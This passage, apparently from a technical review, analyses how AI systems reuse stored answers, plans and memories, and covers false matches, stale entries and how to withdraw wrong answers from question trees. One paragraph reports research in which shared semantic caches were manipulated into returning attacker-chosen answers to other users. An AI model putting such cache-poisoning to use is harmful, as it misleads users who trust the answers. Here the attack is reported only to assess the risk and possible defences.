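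A probability of 0.5 is enough to choose a passage as relevant. Kang and Li require 0.8 to reuse an answer, because a false match puts a wrong answer into another question, while a missed match only adds a search and a call. They chose 0.8 by hand and give no results for other values. Even if the model's probabilities were accurate, one in five matches right at the threshold would be false. Kang and Li trained the smaller model further for its other decisions and measured how well it made them, but did neither for judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

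Matching subquestions by wording does not check whether a subquestion names everything it asks about. In one of their examples, the main model asked "Who sent naval ships to the body of water that joins the Atlantic?" and got "Caesar", which happened to be right because the original question was about the English Channel. Many other bodies of water join the Atlantic, and if a later question about one of them led to the same vague wording, the system would still return "Caesar".

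### Why the saving in calls is smaller than the hit rate

The main model was GPT-4o-mini, and the 1,000 questions came from MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that take two to four steps to answer. The store supplied answers to 23.1% of the subquestions, and calls to the main model fell by 12.9%.

Each new subquestion takes two calls, one to write it and one to answer it, and finding a stored answer saves only the second. A hit rate of 23.1% should therefore save at most 11.6% of the calls. Each question also takes a final call, which lowers the saving further. With three subquestions, a question takes seven calls without storage and about 6.3 with it, a saving of 9.9%. The measured saving is somewhat higher, so some questions must have taken fewer calls for other reasons, such as fewer retries after a failed search.

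The 12.9% doesn't include calls to the smaller model, which took 12.5 of the 20.4 seconds that an average MuSiQue question needed without storage. A hit saves one of these calls because there are no passages to select. But nearly every lookup that finds no identical wording adds at least one, and 77% of lookups ended without a match. Storage therefore probably increased the number of calls to the smaller model. The run with storage may not have been any faster, but Kang and Li don't report how long it took.

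### Did reuse lower accuracy?

Accuracy was 0.642 with reuse and 0.629 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Kang and Li conclude that earlier answers "can be safely reused".

Their test compares only the questions that one run got right and the other got wrong. A net gain of 13 questions and a p-value of 0.18 imply that there were about 80 of these, of which the run with storage got roughly 47 right and the run without it got 34. This gives a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.5 percentage points to a gain of 3.1. This is good evidence against a large loss on this benchmark, but it doesn't exclude a small one.

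The interval is also too narrow because it treats the questions as independent. One wrong stored answer can affect several questions, and asking the questions in a different order would have stored different first answers. Some of the 80 changes may be unrelated to storage, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

Counting the wrongly reused answers would be a direct check, but Kang and Li don't report this count, even in the appendices. They also don't report how many hits came from identical wording and how many from the smaller model's judgment. Their examples of failures all come from runs without storage. Overall accuracy is a weak substitute for the count because more than a third of the final answers were wrong in both runs, and a false match doesn't lower accuracy on a question that the system would have got wrong anyway.

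Kang and Li tested the system without storage on three benchmarks with two main models, but they tested storage in only one of these six combinations. MuSiQue may also be unusually favourable to reuse, because its creators built it by joining single-fact questions into chains, and the same fact can appear in several chains. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an experiment with MuSiQue's released splits. The researchers removed duplicate steps before using the rest to test single facts, which suggests that some steps recur. They also left out 22 training questions that matched a question or subquestion in the development set, from which Kang and Li drew their test questions.

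The development set's 2,417 answerable questions contain 6,404 steps. Counting the duplicates among these steps would show how much of the 23.1% comes from how the benchmark was made. Questions from unconnected users could overlap much less. However, the store started empty, so the rate should rise, by the formula for expected hits, if questions keep coming from the same pool.

### A test in which storage did lower accuracy

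Mohamed, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Workload-Aware Caching for Multi-Agent Systems*, stored the results of subtasks in questions about documents, slide presentations and videos. A planning model splits each question into tasks, such as extracting frames from a video or reading the text in an image, and some tasks use the results of others. The system saves each result under the task's description and the name of the source, and reuses it only if both match exactly. With unlimited storage, the results were:

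| Material | Hit rate | Seconds per question, without and with storage | Score, without and with storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 48.7% | 30.0 and 12.8 | 0.547 and 0.547 |
| Slides | 51.9% | 41.4 and 14.1 | 0.500 and 0.436 |
| Videos | 31.7% | 40.1 and 23.9 | 35.4% and 31.5% |

The scores for documents and slides measure how closely an answer's wording matches that of the correct answer, with 1 for a perfect match. For videos, the score is the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

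Storing answers cut the time taken by 40% to 66%, more than the hit rate in all three cases. Some tasks took 8 to 12 seconds and others less than one, and the hits included many of the slow ones. In DeFT-RAG, the saving was smaller than the hit rate because after each hit the main model still had to do half of its work on that subquestion.

Scores on slides tended to fall as the hit rate rose. When Mohamed and colleagues limited the store's size, common rules for discarding entries gave scores of 0.480 at a hit rate of 20%, 0.461 at 27% and 0.439 at 38%. Matching by meaning scored lower, at 0.391.

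Mohamed and colleagues explain why matching by meaning lowered the score, but not why exact matching also did. Exact matching may have lowered it because the task description leaves out information the result depends on. For example, two questions about the same presentation might both produce the task "find the relevant figure" but need different figures. Patchwork avoided this problem by reusing an answer only when everything H could see matched. DeFT-RAG does much the same by putting all the necessary names into the subquestion. This may be why it showed no loss, although its experiment differs from that of Mohamed and colleagues in many other ways.

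### Storing the plan

DeFT-RAG still has to write every subquestion, even when the answer is already stored. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) suggests storing the subquestions instead, in a table that lists them for each original question. In its experiment, finding passages took 16.7 seconds when the question was split, compared with 0.03 seconds for a simple search. The table would eliminate this delay only if someone asked the original question again in the same words.

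A system can reuse a plan for more questions if it can change the plan's details. Li, Wu and Tan (2025), in *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent*, give the example of two users who ask a phone assistant for tickets, one from Hefei to Beijing for the day after tomorrow and the other from Changsha to Shanghai for tomorrow. The first answer would be wrong for the second user, but both requests need the same steps, such as looking up flights and trains and comparing prices. Their system removes the dates and places, classifies both requests as bookings and compares the remaining text. If the similarity is at least 0.75, it reuses the old plan with the new details.

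Writing a plan took 31.8 seconds on average. The system correctly judged whether two requests were similar about 95% of the time, and Li and colleagues report that it reduced the delay by 93%. Ordinary users would see a much smaller benefit, because only about 30% of requests to such assistants resemble another request. Even if the system produced plans for all of these instantly, average planning time would fall by only about 30%.

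Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Plan Caching*, store plan templates without names or numbers. A small model summarises each task as a keyword, such as "mean calculation", and the system reuses a template only if its keyword is identical. A cheap model then adapts the template to the new task. If there is no match, an expensive model plans the task. Costs fell by 50% on average, and accuracy was 96.6% of what the expensive model achieved without stored templates.

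Much of this saving comes from using a cheaper model, but the cheaper model did badly without the templates. On GAIA, a varied set of tasks for AI assistants, the cheaper model solved 19.4% for $3.16 when it did all the planning. The expensive model solved 37.6% for $69.02. The system with templates solved 37.0% for $16.27.

More reuse went with lower accuracy in this system too. When Zhang and colleagues increased the size of the store in a test on 100 questions about company finances, the hit rate rose from 2% to 46% and accuracy fell from 92% to 85.5%. With so few questions, part of that drop could be chance. But when they also accepted keywords with a similarity just above 60%, the hit rate rose to 64% and accuracy fell to 77%. They report that accuracy was about the same whether or not a task used a stored template, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

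### Storing methods

A stored method leaves the model to work out the answer itself, so a poor match can be harmless. In an example from *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (Wu, Sachan and colleagues, 2026), a model had to find the number of students at a school where 834 students, two-thirds of the total, take music. The closest stored subquestion was "What is the result of dividing 3.6 by 1.6?" Its answer, 2.25, would have been useless, but the stored method explained how to divide decimals, and the model solved the problem correctly.

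Their store contains 32 million subquestions, each with a short description of how to solve it. A model extracted them from about three million worked solutions to mathematics, science and programming problems. When another model starts a new problem, the system has it write its first difficulty as a search query. The system then finds the stored subquestions closest in meaning and inserts their methods into separate attempts at the problem.

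With 30 attempts per problem, accuracy over three models and six benchmarks averaged 59.8% with stored methods and 54.9% without them. In both cases, Wu and colleagues evaluated the eight attempts in which the model seemed most confident, which they judged mainly by how short the attempts were. Without storage or selection, the average was 50.0%.

Dividing problems into subquestions helped modestly. When the store instead held one method for each whole problem, the one model tested averaged 43.1% on three benchmarks, down from 44.9%. The store also did little for a model probably trained on much the same solutions, perhaps because the model had already learned the methods. With the store, that model scored 1.6 percentage points higher on competition mathematics, 1.4 points lower on science questions and about the same on programming.

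The store doesn't reduce computation, because the model generates just as many attempts as it would without the store. One attempt takes about ten seconds, and each search adds at most two. Creating the store also took a model call for each of the 32 million methods.

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) let a model build its own store as it worked through a series of problems. The store is a text of strategies and code snippets, which the model revises without being told whether its answers were right. One version includes the whole text in every prompt, so it needs no matching. The other first finds the three most similar earlier problems and uses them to update the text.

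The largest gain was on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers into an arithmetic expression equal to 24. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 10% to 99% after it stored a short program that tries every combination. With similar instructions and an empty store, it reached only 19%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and improved from 12% to 14%. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, solved too few problems to build a useful store and filled it with flawed or incomplete methods. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now well behind the best models.

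On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Claude's accuracy rose from 23% to 50% with a working store, but the instructions alone brought it to 37%. The working store also at least doubled Claude's average output, from 494 tokens with an empty store to 1,035 or 1,831, depending on the version. However, Suzgun and colleagues expect the store to save tokens over time because the model no longer has to rediscover the same methods.

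Belcak and colleagues generate programs from solved problems. Unlike written methods, these programs can be run by a computer with only a little help from a small model. The system finds a program by comparing the new request with earlier ones. They took the programs that had solved their original problem and tested them on versions of it with different wording and numbers. The programs were right 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Their accuracy on the original problems matters less for reuse, because the model that wrote each program had feedback on whether its result matched the correct answer.

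### Which savings would carry over to people

Prompt caching can lower the cost of model calls without reducing the number of answers the model writes. The provider stores the model's internal processing of text that many calls share, such as standing instructions, but the model still writes every response. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports that this reduced charges by 41% to 80% on long tasks. Prompt caching would save nothing if people did the work, but it is a useful baseline for systems that store answers to save money, because it carries no risk of a wrong stored answer.

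The other systems would save people different kinds of work:

| System | What it reuses | Work that people in the model's place would be spared |
|---|---|---|
| *DeFT-RAG* | Answers to subquestions | Answering 23% of subquestions, but not writing them |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Results of subtasks | Any repeated judgments, but much of the measured time was for machine work such as extracting video frames |
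| Li and colleagues | Plans | Planning a repeated type of request |
| Zhang and colleagues | Plan templates | Expert planning, which a less skilled worker would take over |
| Wu and colleagues | Methods for subquestions | None measured |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Strategies and code | Little, except where the stored code solves the problem |
| Belcak and colleagues | Programs | Nearly all the work on a repeated type of problem |

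No people answered subquestions in these tests, so even the DeFT-RAG figure is only a rough guide to human effort. People who both wrote and answered the subquestions would save about 13% of their steps if they repeated subquestions as often as the model did. But they would probably vary their wording more than a single model does, and they might forget to name everything a subquestion asks about, so there could be fewer matches. However, each match could save far more work in a deeper tree, because it would replace a whole subtree.

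## Measured harm from false matches and wrong stored answers

Researchers who build caches for chat assistants and search engines have counted false matches, where a cache reuses an answer wrongly. Kang and Li did not count these for DeFT-RAG. The chat and search caches store answers to users' whole requests instead of subquestions, but they match questions by meaning in much the same way.

### Why no single threshold works well

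A semantic cache reuses the answer to the most similar stored question if the similarity score exceeds a threshold. A perfect match scores 1. *TweakLLM* (2025) reports a test of this method on pairs of questions, some of which ask the same thing. With one model and a threshold of 0.97, 3% of the matches were false, and the cache found only about a fifth of the pairs that ask the same thing.

Right and wrong matches overlap in score because the score reflects how much two questions have in common overall, while the answer can depend on a single word. "Who is the mayor of Boston?" and "Who was the first mayor of Boston?" are very similar but need different answers. Questions that share an answer can score lower. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026), "best workout plan for weight loss" and "best workout routine to lose weight" score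 only 0.89, although a human reviewer accepted the answer to one for the other.

Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, measured this overlap on 45,000 classification prompts. Right and wrong matches had largely the same range of scores, and the best threshold varied widely from one stored prompt to another. They also compared fixed thresholds with vCache, their own system, in which the user sets a limit on the error rate. The last column below divides their error rate by the hit rate:

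| Rule for reuse | Hit rate | Wrong answers among all prompts | Wrong answers among hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.99 | 37% | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| Threshold 0.98 | 53% | 4.1% | 7.7% |
| Threshold 0.97 | 67% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| vCache, limit 2% | 41% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| vCache, limit 3% | 46% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| vCache, limit 5% | 54% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

For a question tree that relies on a reused answer, the relevant error rate is the one in the last column, which is always higher than the published rate. The difference is largest when hits are rare. In Cui and colleagues' test on web searches, vCache had an error limit of 1% and a hit rate of 3.5%, so it could have stayed within the limit even if 29% of the reused answers had been wrong. In tests of this kind, its error rate was between 12% and 55% of the limit, which would put the share of reused answers that were wrong between about 3% and 16%.

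The hit rates in the table are probably higher than ordinary use would produce. The prompts came from a website where people compare chat models, and the benchmark adds paraphrases written by a language model.

With a fixed threshold, errors also become more common as the store fills, because a fuller store is more likely to contain a question that is similar to the new one but not the same. At a threshold of 0.99, the error rate reached 1.7% after 150,000 web searches. A short trial can therefore underestimate both false matches and savings.

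### Keeping errors below a chosen limit

vCache learns a separate rule for each stored question. When a new question arrives, it goes through four steps:

1. It finds the closest stored question and the similarity score.
2. It looks up how earlier questions compared with that entry: their scores, and whether the stored answer would have been right for them.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve to these results, which gives the probability that the stored answer is right at the new score. Because the curve rests on few results, vCache uses a cautious estimate from the low end of the plausible range.
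4. It either reuses the answer or asks the model. If it asks the model, it compares the new answer with the stored one and adds the result to the entry's record.

The choice in the last step is partly random. Suppose the stored answer is right with probability c and vCache reuses it with probability u. The chance of returning a wrong answer is then u(1 − c), and to keep this below the limit δ, vCache needs

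u ≤ δ / (1 − c)

With an error limit of 1%, vCache can reuse a stored answer one time in five if the answer is 95% likely to be right, and every time if it is at least 99% likely to be right.

The guarantee assumes that the S-shaped curve describes how the chance of a right answer rises with similarity, and that the questions are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Schroeder and colleagues checked the curve on the two stored prompts with the most results (42 and 33) and on all prompts together. It fitted reasonably well, but most stored prompts have far fewer results.

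The assumption of a fixed mix would often fail in question trees, because their subquestions cluster by topic. Cui and colleagues ran 15 tests, combining five sets of prompts with three error-rate limits. One set was sorted by category, which makes it similar to a question tree. With fixed thresholds, the error rate exceeded the limit in five or six tests, by up to a factor of ten. With a threshold chosen from the first tenth of the prompts, it exceeded the limit by up to a factor of 18 on the sorted set. vCache exceeded the limit in one test, also on the sorted set, with an error rate of about 2.9% against a limit of 2%.

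Cui and colleagues' own system, Surplus, stayed within the limit in all 15 tests. It pools the results for stored questions that are paraphrases of one another. It also sends the model a random sample of the questions it would otherwise have answered from storage, and reuses fewer answers if the sample reveals too many errors. On the unsorted sets it had 40% more hits than vCache. *MVR-cache* (2026) keeps vCache's rule but must be trained to compare questions in segments, which also increased hits while errors stayed below the limit.

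These methods would take a lot of human time if people gave the answers, because each result in an entry's record requires a fresh answer. vCache doesn't reuse an entry's answer until the entry has at least four results. If each answer took 15 minutes, H would spend an hour answering repeats of a question before the stored answer saved any work. In Cui and colleagues' tests on unsorted prompts, 33% to 64% of lookups found an entry with fewer than four results.

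A system can also have a model judge every possible match before reusing an answer, as DeFT-RAG does. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) objects that this adds a model call to many requests and removes much of the gain in speed. That delay matters little when answering the question again would take a person 15 minutes. But the judge will make mistakes too, and the 2026 paper's evaluation assumed a perfect judge.

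### What the limit leaves out

vCache counts a stored answer as right if it agrees with the answer the model would give now. The limit therefore does not cover answers that were wrong when stored. If the model makes the same mistake again, vCache records the stored answer as right and becomes more willing to reuse it. If the stored answer is right and the new one is wrong, vCache counts an error against the stored answer.

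If the guarantee's assumptions hold, a system with the cache is at most δ less accurate than one that asks the model every time. This is useful if the model is reliable. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 63% of two-step questions correctly, 31% of three-step questions and 19% of four-step questions. If a cache stored its answers to the four-step questions, about four in five would be wrong, and vCache could still meet a limit of 1%.

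The limit also depends on who decides whether two answers agree. For long answers, vCache uses a language model to judge agreement. When Cui and colleagues repeated one of their tests with a strict model as the judge, vCache's hit rate at a limit of 1% was 3%, compared with about 16% on the same prompts using the benchmark's own labels. Human reviewers were also stricter than the benchmark's labels on web searches, so the published error rates for those searches are probably too low.

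All of these figures come from laboratory tests that replay saved prompts. The web searches are real, but the caches did not serve real users, and no operator of a deployed cache appears to have published its rate of false matches. Schroeder and colleagues write that the lack of guarantees has been a main reason companies' attempts to use semantic caches failed, but they give no figures. In the slides *Verified Semantic Prompt Caching*, Schroeder, Desai and colleagues quote one unnamed researcher at a car-sharing company who wanted to use a semantic cache and could not.

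People can also cause false matches on purpose. In laboratory tests, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*From Similarity to Vulnerability*, 2026) made shared caches return answers of their choosing to other users' questions. They found that defences make the cache less efficient. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) proposes a filter that rejects suspicious matches, but no known defence prevents the problem completely.

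### Mistakes in an agent's memory

Many language-model agents store their past attempts and consult the most similar ones when they start a new task. Any harm from bad entries should be milder in an agent's memory than in a table of stored answers, because the agent can depart from an old attempt, while the table returns its entry unchanged.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with three agents based on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital patients' records, one predicts the path a car should take, and one identifies attacks on a computer network. They worked through 2,392, 2,000 and 1,200 tasks, starting with 100 to 180 examples in memory. The researchers varied what each agent added afterwards:

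| What the agent added | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages are the share of tasks each agent completed successfully. The agents did worse when they stored every attempt than when they stored nothing, though the difference was clear for only two of them. The agent for patient records failed 87% of its tasks when it stored every attempt, so most of what it stored was wrong.

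Xiong and colleagues also found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output too, a pattern they call experience-following. They measured this as a correlation between similarity scores, so it doesn't show what share of stored errors reappeared.

A second comparison comes closer to isolating the harm. The researchers gave the driving agent the same examples as before but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. The agent did better with the corrected examples from the start. The gap widened in the runs that had stored every attempt or only those a model had approved, as would happen if new mistakes were entering the memory and causing more. In the run with the strict check, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent's own attempts were slightly more useful than the corrected ones. When the researchers instead added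 errors to the starting examples and stored nothing new, performance fell sharply within 500 tasks.

Few real systems could match the strict check, because it uses the known right answers. The language model was a much weaker filter. In the patient-records test, it approved about 1,780 attempts, but the agent solved only about 750 tasks, so more than half of the approved attempts were wrong. Adding the approved attempts still nearly doubled accuracy compared with adding none. In the driving test, the agent did worse with the same kind of filter than with no attempts added.

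A weak filter can also remove good entries. Xiong and colleagues let each judge delete stored attempts that had often led to poor results. Accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when the strict check was the judge, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when the language model was.

Agents can also store general rules that they draw from their attempts. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared agents that kept such rules for later tasks with agents that wrote rules for one task and then discarded them. The tasks took place in simulated households and a simulated online shop:

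| Model and task | Rules discarded | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Keeping rules lowered success in all four cases, with the largest drop for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks. Wang and colleagues propose that a bad rule can also produce new bad rules. The agent would follow the rule, store a record of its actions, and later draw the same mistaken lesson from that record, perhaps after someone has deleted the original rule. They found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account, but note that these don't prove causation. Some of the loss may come from sound rules that the agent applied to unsuitable tasks, which would be closer to a false match than to a wrong stored answer.

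Zhou and colleagues measured the harm from stale answers by editing the facts behind multi-step questions while a system was answering them. Several agent memories keep a tally of how often each entry has helped or failed, and drop the entry when its tally gets too low. In one example, an edit reduced a stored method's accuracy from 100% to 37%, but the method had so many earlier successes on record that it stayed in use until the end of the test and gave 2,427 stale answers. About half of 156 stale entries were still in use when the test ended.

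Storing answers still helped in this test when the system verified each entry before relying on it. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 64.8%, with fewer calls. The model's own multi-step reasoning was so unreliable that using verified entries worked better, even though some of the facts changed.

### Fresh votes on every step

Meyerson and colleagues avoided stored mistakes in their million-move puzzle by getting every vote from a new call to the model. If the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, which is roughly its error rate when its responses are short, independent votes with a required lead of three give an expected total of about 0.001 wrong moves over the whole run. If the system instead saved the first reply and reused it for the other two votes, that reply would always win. The expected total would then be about 1,049 wrong moves, and the chance of a perfect run would be practically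 zero.

The loss is smaller if only some votes come from storage. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time and always makes the same mistake, the formula for a three-vote lead gives:

| Votes taken from one stored answer | Chance that the wrong answer wins | The same chance if the stored answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015% | – |
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.26% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 5% | 100% |

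A system could therefore reuse a stored answer as a single vote with little risk, even across many trees, because fresh votes would nearly always overrule a wrong one. But this saves only one call out of an average of 3.3. Most of the saving from storage comes from skipping the fresh votes, which also removes the means of correcting a wrong answer.

Voting required the filter that discarded long or badly formatted responses, even though each vote was freshly generated. Without the filter, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected from independent errors. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. A system that stores answers could likewise avoid saving those from long or badly formatted responses.

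For harder cases, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question for each vote, so that an unusual response to one wording doesn't affect every vote. A semantic cache would match the reworded questions and return the same stored answer to each, so the votes would have to bypass it.

The run is also a favourable case for voting because each call received a correct strategy for the puzzle, and every move had one right answer that the system could compare exactly. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where models also had to decide how to split the problem. They leave open whether important real-world problems can be divided into steps this simple.

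## Finding and withdrawing a wrong stored answer

Deleting a wrong answer from the table stops later trees from looking it up, but it doesn't correct answers already derived from it. Suppose the table holds 15,507 for 3 × 5019, where the right answer is 15,057, and a worker used it to answer 300 × 5019 with 1,550,700. If someone corrects the entry for 3 × 5019, the entry for 300 × 5019 stays wrong, and a tree that looks it up never reaches the corrected question below it. To repair this, a system needs a record of which answers used which, a way to notice the error, and a rule for what to redo.

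In a question tree, software can keep the record automatically because it supplies everything H sees. It only has to list the answers each workspace displayed and those H passed on behind closed pointers. The list may be too long, since H may have ignored some answers. *MemShift* (2026), a paper on the personal memories of language-model agents, notes that a record of what a model read only approximates what its output depends on. The list can also be too short if someone works on several workspaces and remembers an answer from an earlier one.

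### Persistent workspaces

In the designs described so far, work on a question ends when H replies. Ought also proposed persistent workspaces, which stay open after the first reply. Each can start with the answer "I don't know". The system then shows the workspace to one worker after another, and each makes a small improvement or passes. If a worker changes the reply, the system sends the new reply to the parent workspace and marks the parent as stale, which means that another worker should look at it again, though its answer may still be right. If someone rewords a subquestion, the system also marks the workspace for that subquestion as stale.

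Ought described this for trees in which each workspace has one parent. When many trees share a stored answer, the system has to mark all the parents.

No worker sees more than one workspace, so software has to choose which one to show next. Ought's proposal left open how it should choose. Ought thought that going through all the workspaces repeatedly might be enough for the answers to become good eventually, but that the order could make a big difference to efficiency. It also left open how this kind of gradual improvement relates to making the whole system more reliable.

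### Edits in Patchwork

Patchwork's data never changes once it is in the datastore. A corrected answer is therefore new data with a new address, and existing pointers still lead to the old answer.

Ought lists edits among Patchwork's unsolved problems. In its example, a worker asks a question that leads to a large tree, and the next worker realises that the question should have been different. The second worker can ask the new question and attach pointers to the old question and its tree, so that the workers below can open the old tree and reuse parts of it. But those workers have to spend time finding the parts that still apply, and the developers thought this would need more work to become as convenient as editing. The two cases they considered especially important were asking again with a larger budget and asking again about a slightly different object. They wrote that they should reconsider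 allowing real edits if a system with unchangeable data could not imitate them well.

Stored actions offer a partial solution. If someone replaces the saved action that gave the wrong reply and reruns the root question, the system calls H only where the correction changes what H sees. A workspace that passes the reply on without opening its pointer needs no new human work. But someone still has to know which root questions to rerun.

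### Self-adjusting computation and truth maintenance

Ought suggested that persistent workspaces might amount to a version of self-adjusting computation, a method for updating a program's output when part of its input changes. The method grew out of work by Acar, Blelloch and Harper (2002), in *Adaptive Functional Programming*. Their programs keep every value that might change in a special cell. Whenever a piece of code reads one cell and writes its result to another, the program records a link between the two, together with the code. After a change, it updates the output in four steps:

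1. It puts every recorded read of the changed cell in a queue, in the order in which the reads first happened.
2. It takes the earliest read and deletes all the work that happened inside it, including any later reads waiting in the queue.
3. It runs the code for that read again with the new value.
4. It compares the new result with the old one. If they differ, it adds the reads of that result to the queue. If they are the same, the change goes no further along this path.

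The deletion in the second step matters because the new value may send the program down a different branch, and code from the old branch could then fail or run forever. In a question tree, a worker who sees a corrected answer may no longer need the subquestions that came after it, so revising those first would waste work.

Acar and colleagues proved that updating the output gives the same result as running the whole program again. The time an update takes depends mainly on how much code has to run again and how much old work it replaces. When someone adds an item to the end of a list of n items, their version of Quicksort, a standard sorting method, updates its output in average time proportional to log n. Sorting the whole list again takes about n times as long.

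They contrasted their method with memoization, which has to go through the program from the start to find the parts that haven't changed. But the two work best together, because the links identify the work to redo and the stored results avoid repeating the rest. According to *An experimental analysis of self-adjusting computation*, following the links alone is often no faster than starting again, while programs that also reuse stored results respond to small changes orders of magnitude faster.

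Build systems, which assemble software from its source files, face the same problem when a programmer edits one file. Some also stop when a step produces the same output as before, which Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones (2020) call early cutoff.

Truth maintenance systems, which Doyle introduced in 1979, store the reasons for each belief. If those reasons fail, the system withdraws the belief, along with any beliefs that relied on it. In a later version by de Kleer (1986), each belief is labeled with the sets of assumptions it rests on. A belief can be withdrawn without working out a replacement. This is useful for a question tree because software can immediately withdraw a thousand answers that would take people weeks to redo. The system can then ask H for a new answer only when someone needs it. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) describes Adapton, a programming system that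 similarly marks results as out of date and updates them on demand.

All these methods are harder to use with people. *Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (2026) points out that the classical ones assume pure functions and results that a program can compare exactly. A second worker may word a reply differently or disagree with the first for reasons unrelated to the correction, and the system would then send a needless change up the tree. The system could avoid much of this by showing workers the old reply and asking whether it needs to change, as persistent workspaces do, but workers may then leave a wrong reply in place because it looks plausible.

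### A correction that affects 1,000 trees

Suppose 1,000 trees use the same wrong figure for a country's population. In each tree, every question splits into two until the fifth level below the root, for a total of 63 questions. The population question is at the bottom level, the trees share nothing else, and H answers each question in one call.

After someone corrects the figure, the system looks up the 1,000 questions that used it and has a worker redo each one. The system moves up to that question's parent only if the reply changes. For example, if the question is whether the country has more than 10 million people, and both the old and new figures are above 10 million, nothing further up needs to change.

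If each redone reply changes with probability q, the expected number of calls per tree is:

1 + q + q² + q³ + q⁴

The table includes one call to correct the figure itself:

| What the system redoes | Calls to H | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 trees | 62,001 | 15,500 |
| Every question above the error | 5,001 | 1,250 |
| Only as far as replies change, q = 50% | About 1,940 | 485 |
| Only as far as replies change, q = 20% | About 1,250 | 313 |

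With q = 50%, only about 31 of the 1,000 root answers change. Redoing every question above the error would produce the same 31 new answers but take more than twice as many calls. The saving grows with depth. In trees with ten levels below the root, starting again would take 2,046 calls per tree, while the repair would still take fewer than two on average.

Repairing a tree saves little work if the wrong answer determined how a worker split the root question. For example, if a tree about a customer's tax began with the wrong country of residence, nearly all its later subquestions were about the wrong tax system, and a new worker has to start again. The new worker can still reuse stored answers to subquestions that have come up in other trees.

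A system without dependency records can't identify which trees used the figure, so it can't carry out any of the repairs that need less computation. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) observes that teams in this position tend to either keep using outdated results or rerun everything.

### How long a wrong answer stays in use

A simple way to find errors is to answer some questions afresh and compare the results with the stored answers. Suppose a system does this for 2% of reuses, and a fresh answer exposes a wrong stored answer 90% of the time. Each reuse of a wrong answer then has a 1.8% chance of exposing it, so the system uses it about 56 times on average before catching it (1/0.018). The wrong answer has a 16% chance of going undetected through 100 reuses, and the system needs 165 reuses for a 95% chance of catching it.

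When a fresh worker disagrees with a stored answer, either one may be wrong. If 5% of stored answers are wrong and fresh workers are also wrong 5% of the time, about half of disagreements come from the fresh worker's mistake. The system should therefore settle a disagreement with a vote or an expert instead of automatically replacing the stored answer.

The fresh worker may also repeat an error from further down. If the stored answer to 3 × 5019 is wrong, someone who looks it up while answering 300 × 5019 again will get the same wrong product. Ignoring the table for the whole subtree would avoid this, but could take dozens of calls. Checking each entry separately, and accepting the stored answers below it for the moment, takes less work. Each check then needs only one worker and finds an error in the entry where it arose.

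The average of 56 reuses is the same for common and rare questions. But some reuses do more damage, because the wrong answer becomes part of another stored answer that many trees look up. If each reuse affects k trees and the system checks a share r of reuses, a wrong answer affects k/(0.9r) trees on average. To keep this average at 56, the system must raise r in proportion to k. At k = 50, it would have to check every reuse, and storing answers would no longer save work.

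Minimising the total number of calls leads to a more moderate rule. Suppose the system expects N reuses, the stored answer is wrong with probability p, and each affected tree takes L calls to repair. Checks and repairs together then take about rN + pkL/(0.9r) calls, which is lowest at:

r = √(pkL / (0.9N))

The best rate therefore rises with the square root of k. For N = 1,000, p = 5% and the 1.94 calls per tree from the population example, the two rules give:

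| Trees affected by each reuse | Rate that limits the damage to 56 trees | Rate that takes the fewest calls | Trees affected on average at the second rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.0% | 107 |
| 10 | 20% | 3.3% | 339 |
| 50 | 100% | 7.3% | 757 |

The second rule counts only the work of repair. If people act on wrong root answers before anyone corrects them, L should be much larger. For answers with very many dependents, voting before storing them makes more sense than checking them afterwards.

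Asking again doesn't reliably find mistakes that most workers share. Suppose 80% of workers give the same wrong answer. Only one fresh answer in five will differ from the stored one, so the first disagreement comes after 250 reuses on average. If five workers then vote, the wrong answer wins 94% of the time. The system would reuse it more than 4,300 times on average before a vote overturned it. If all workers shared the mistake, asking again would never reveal it.

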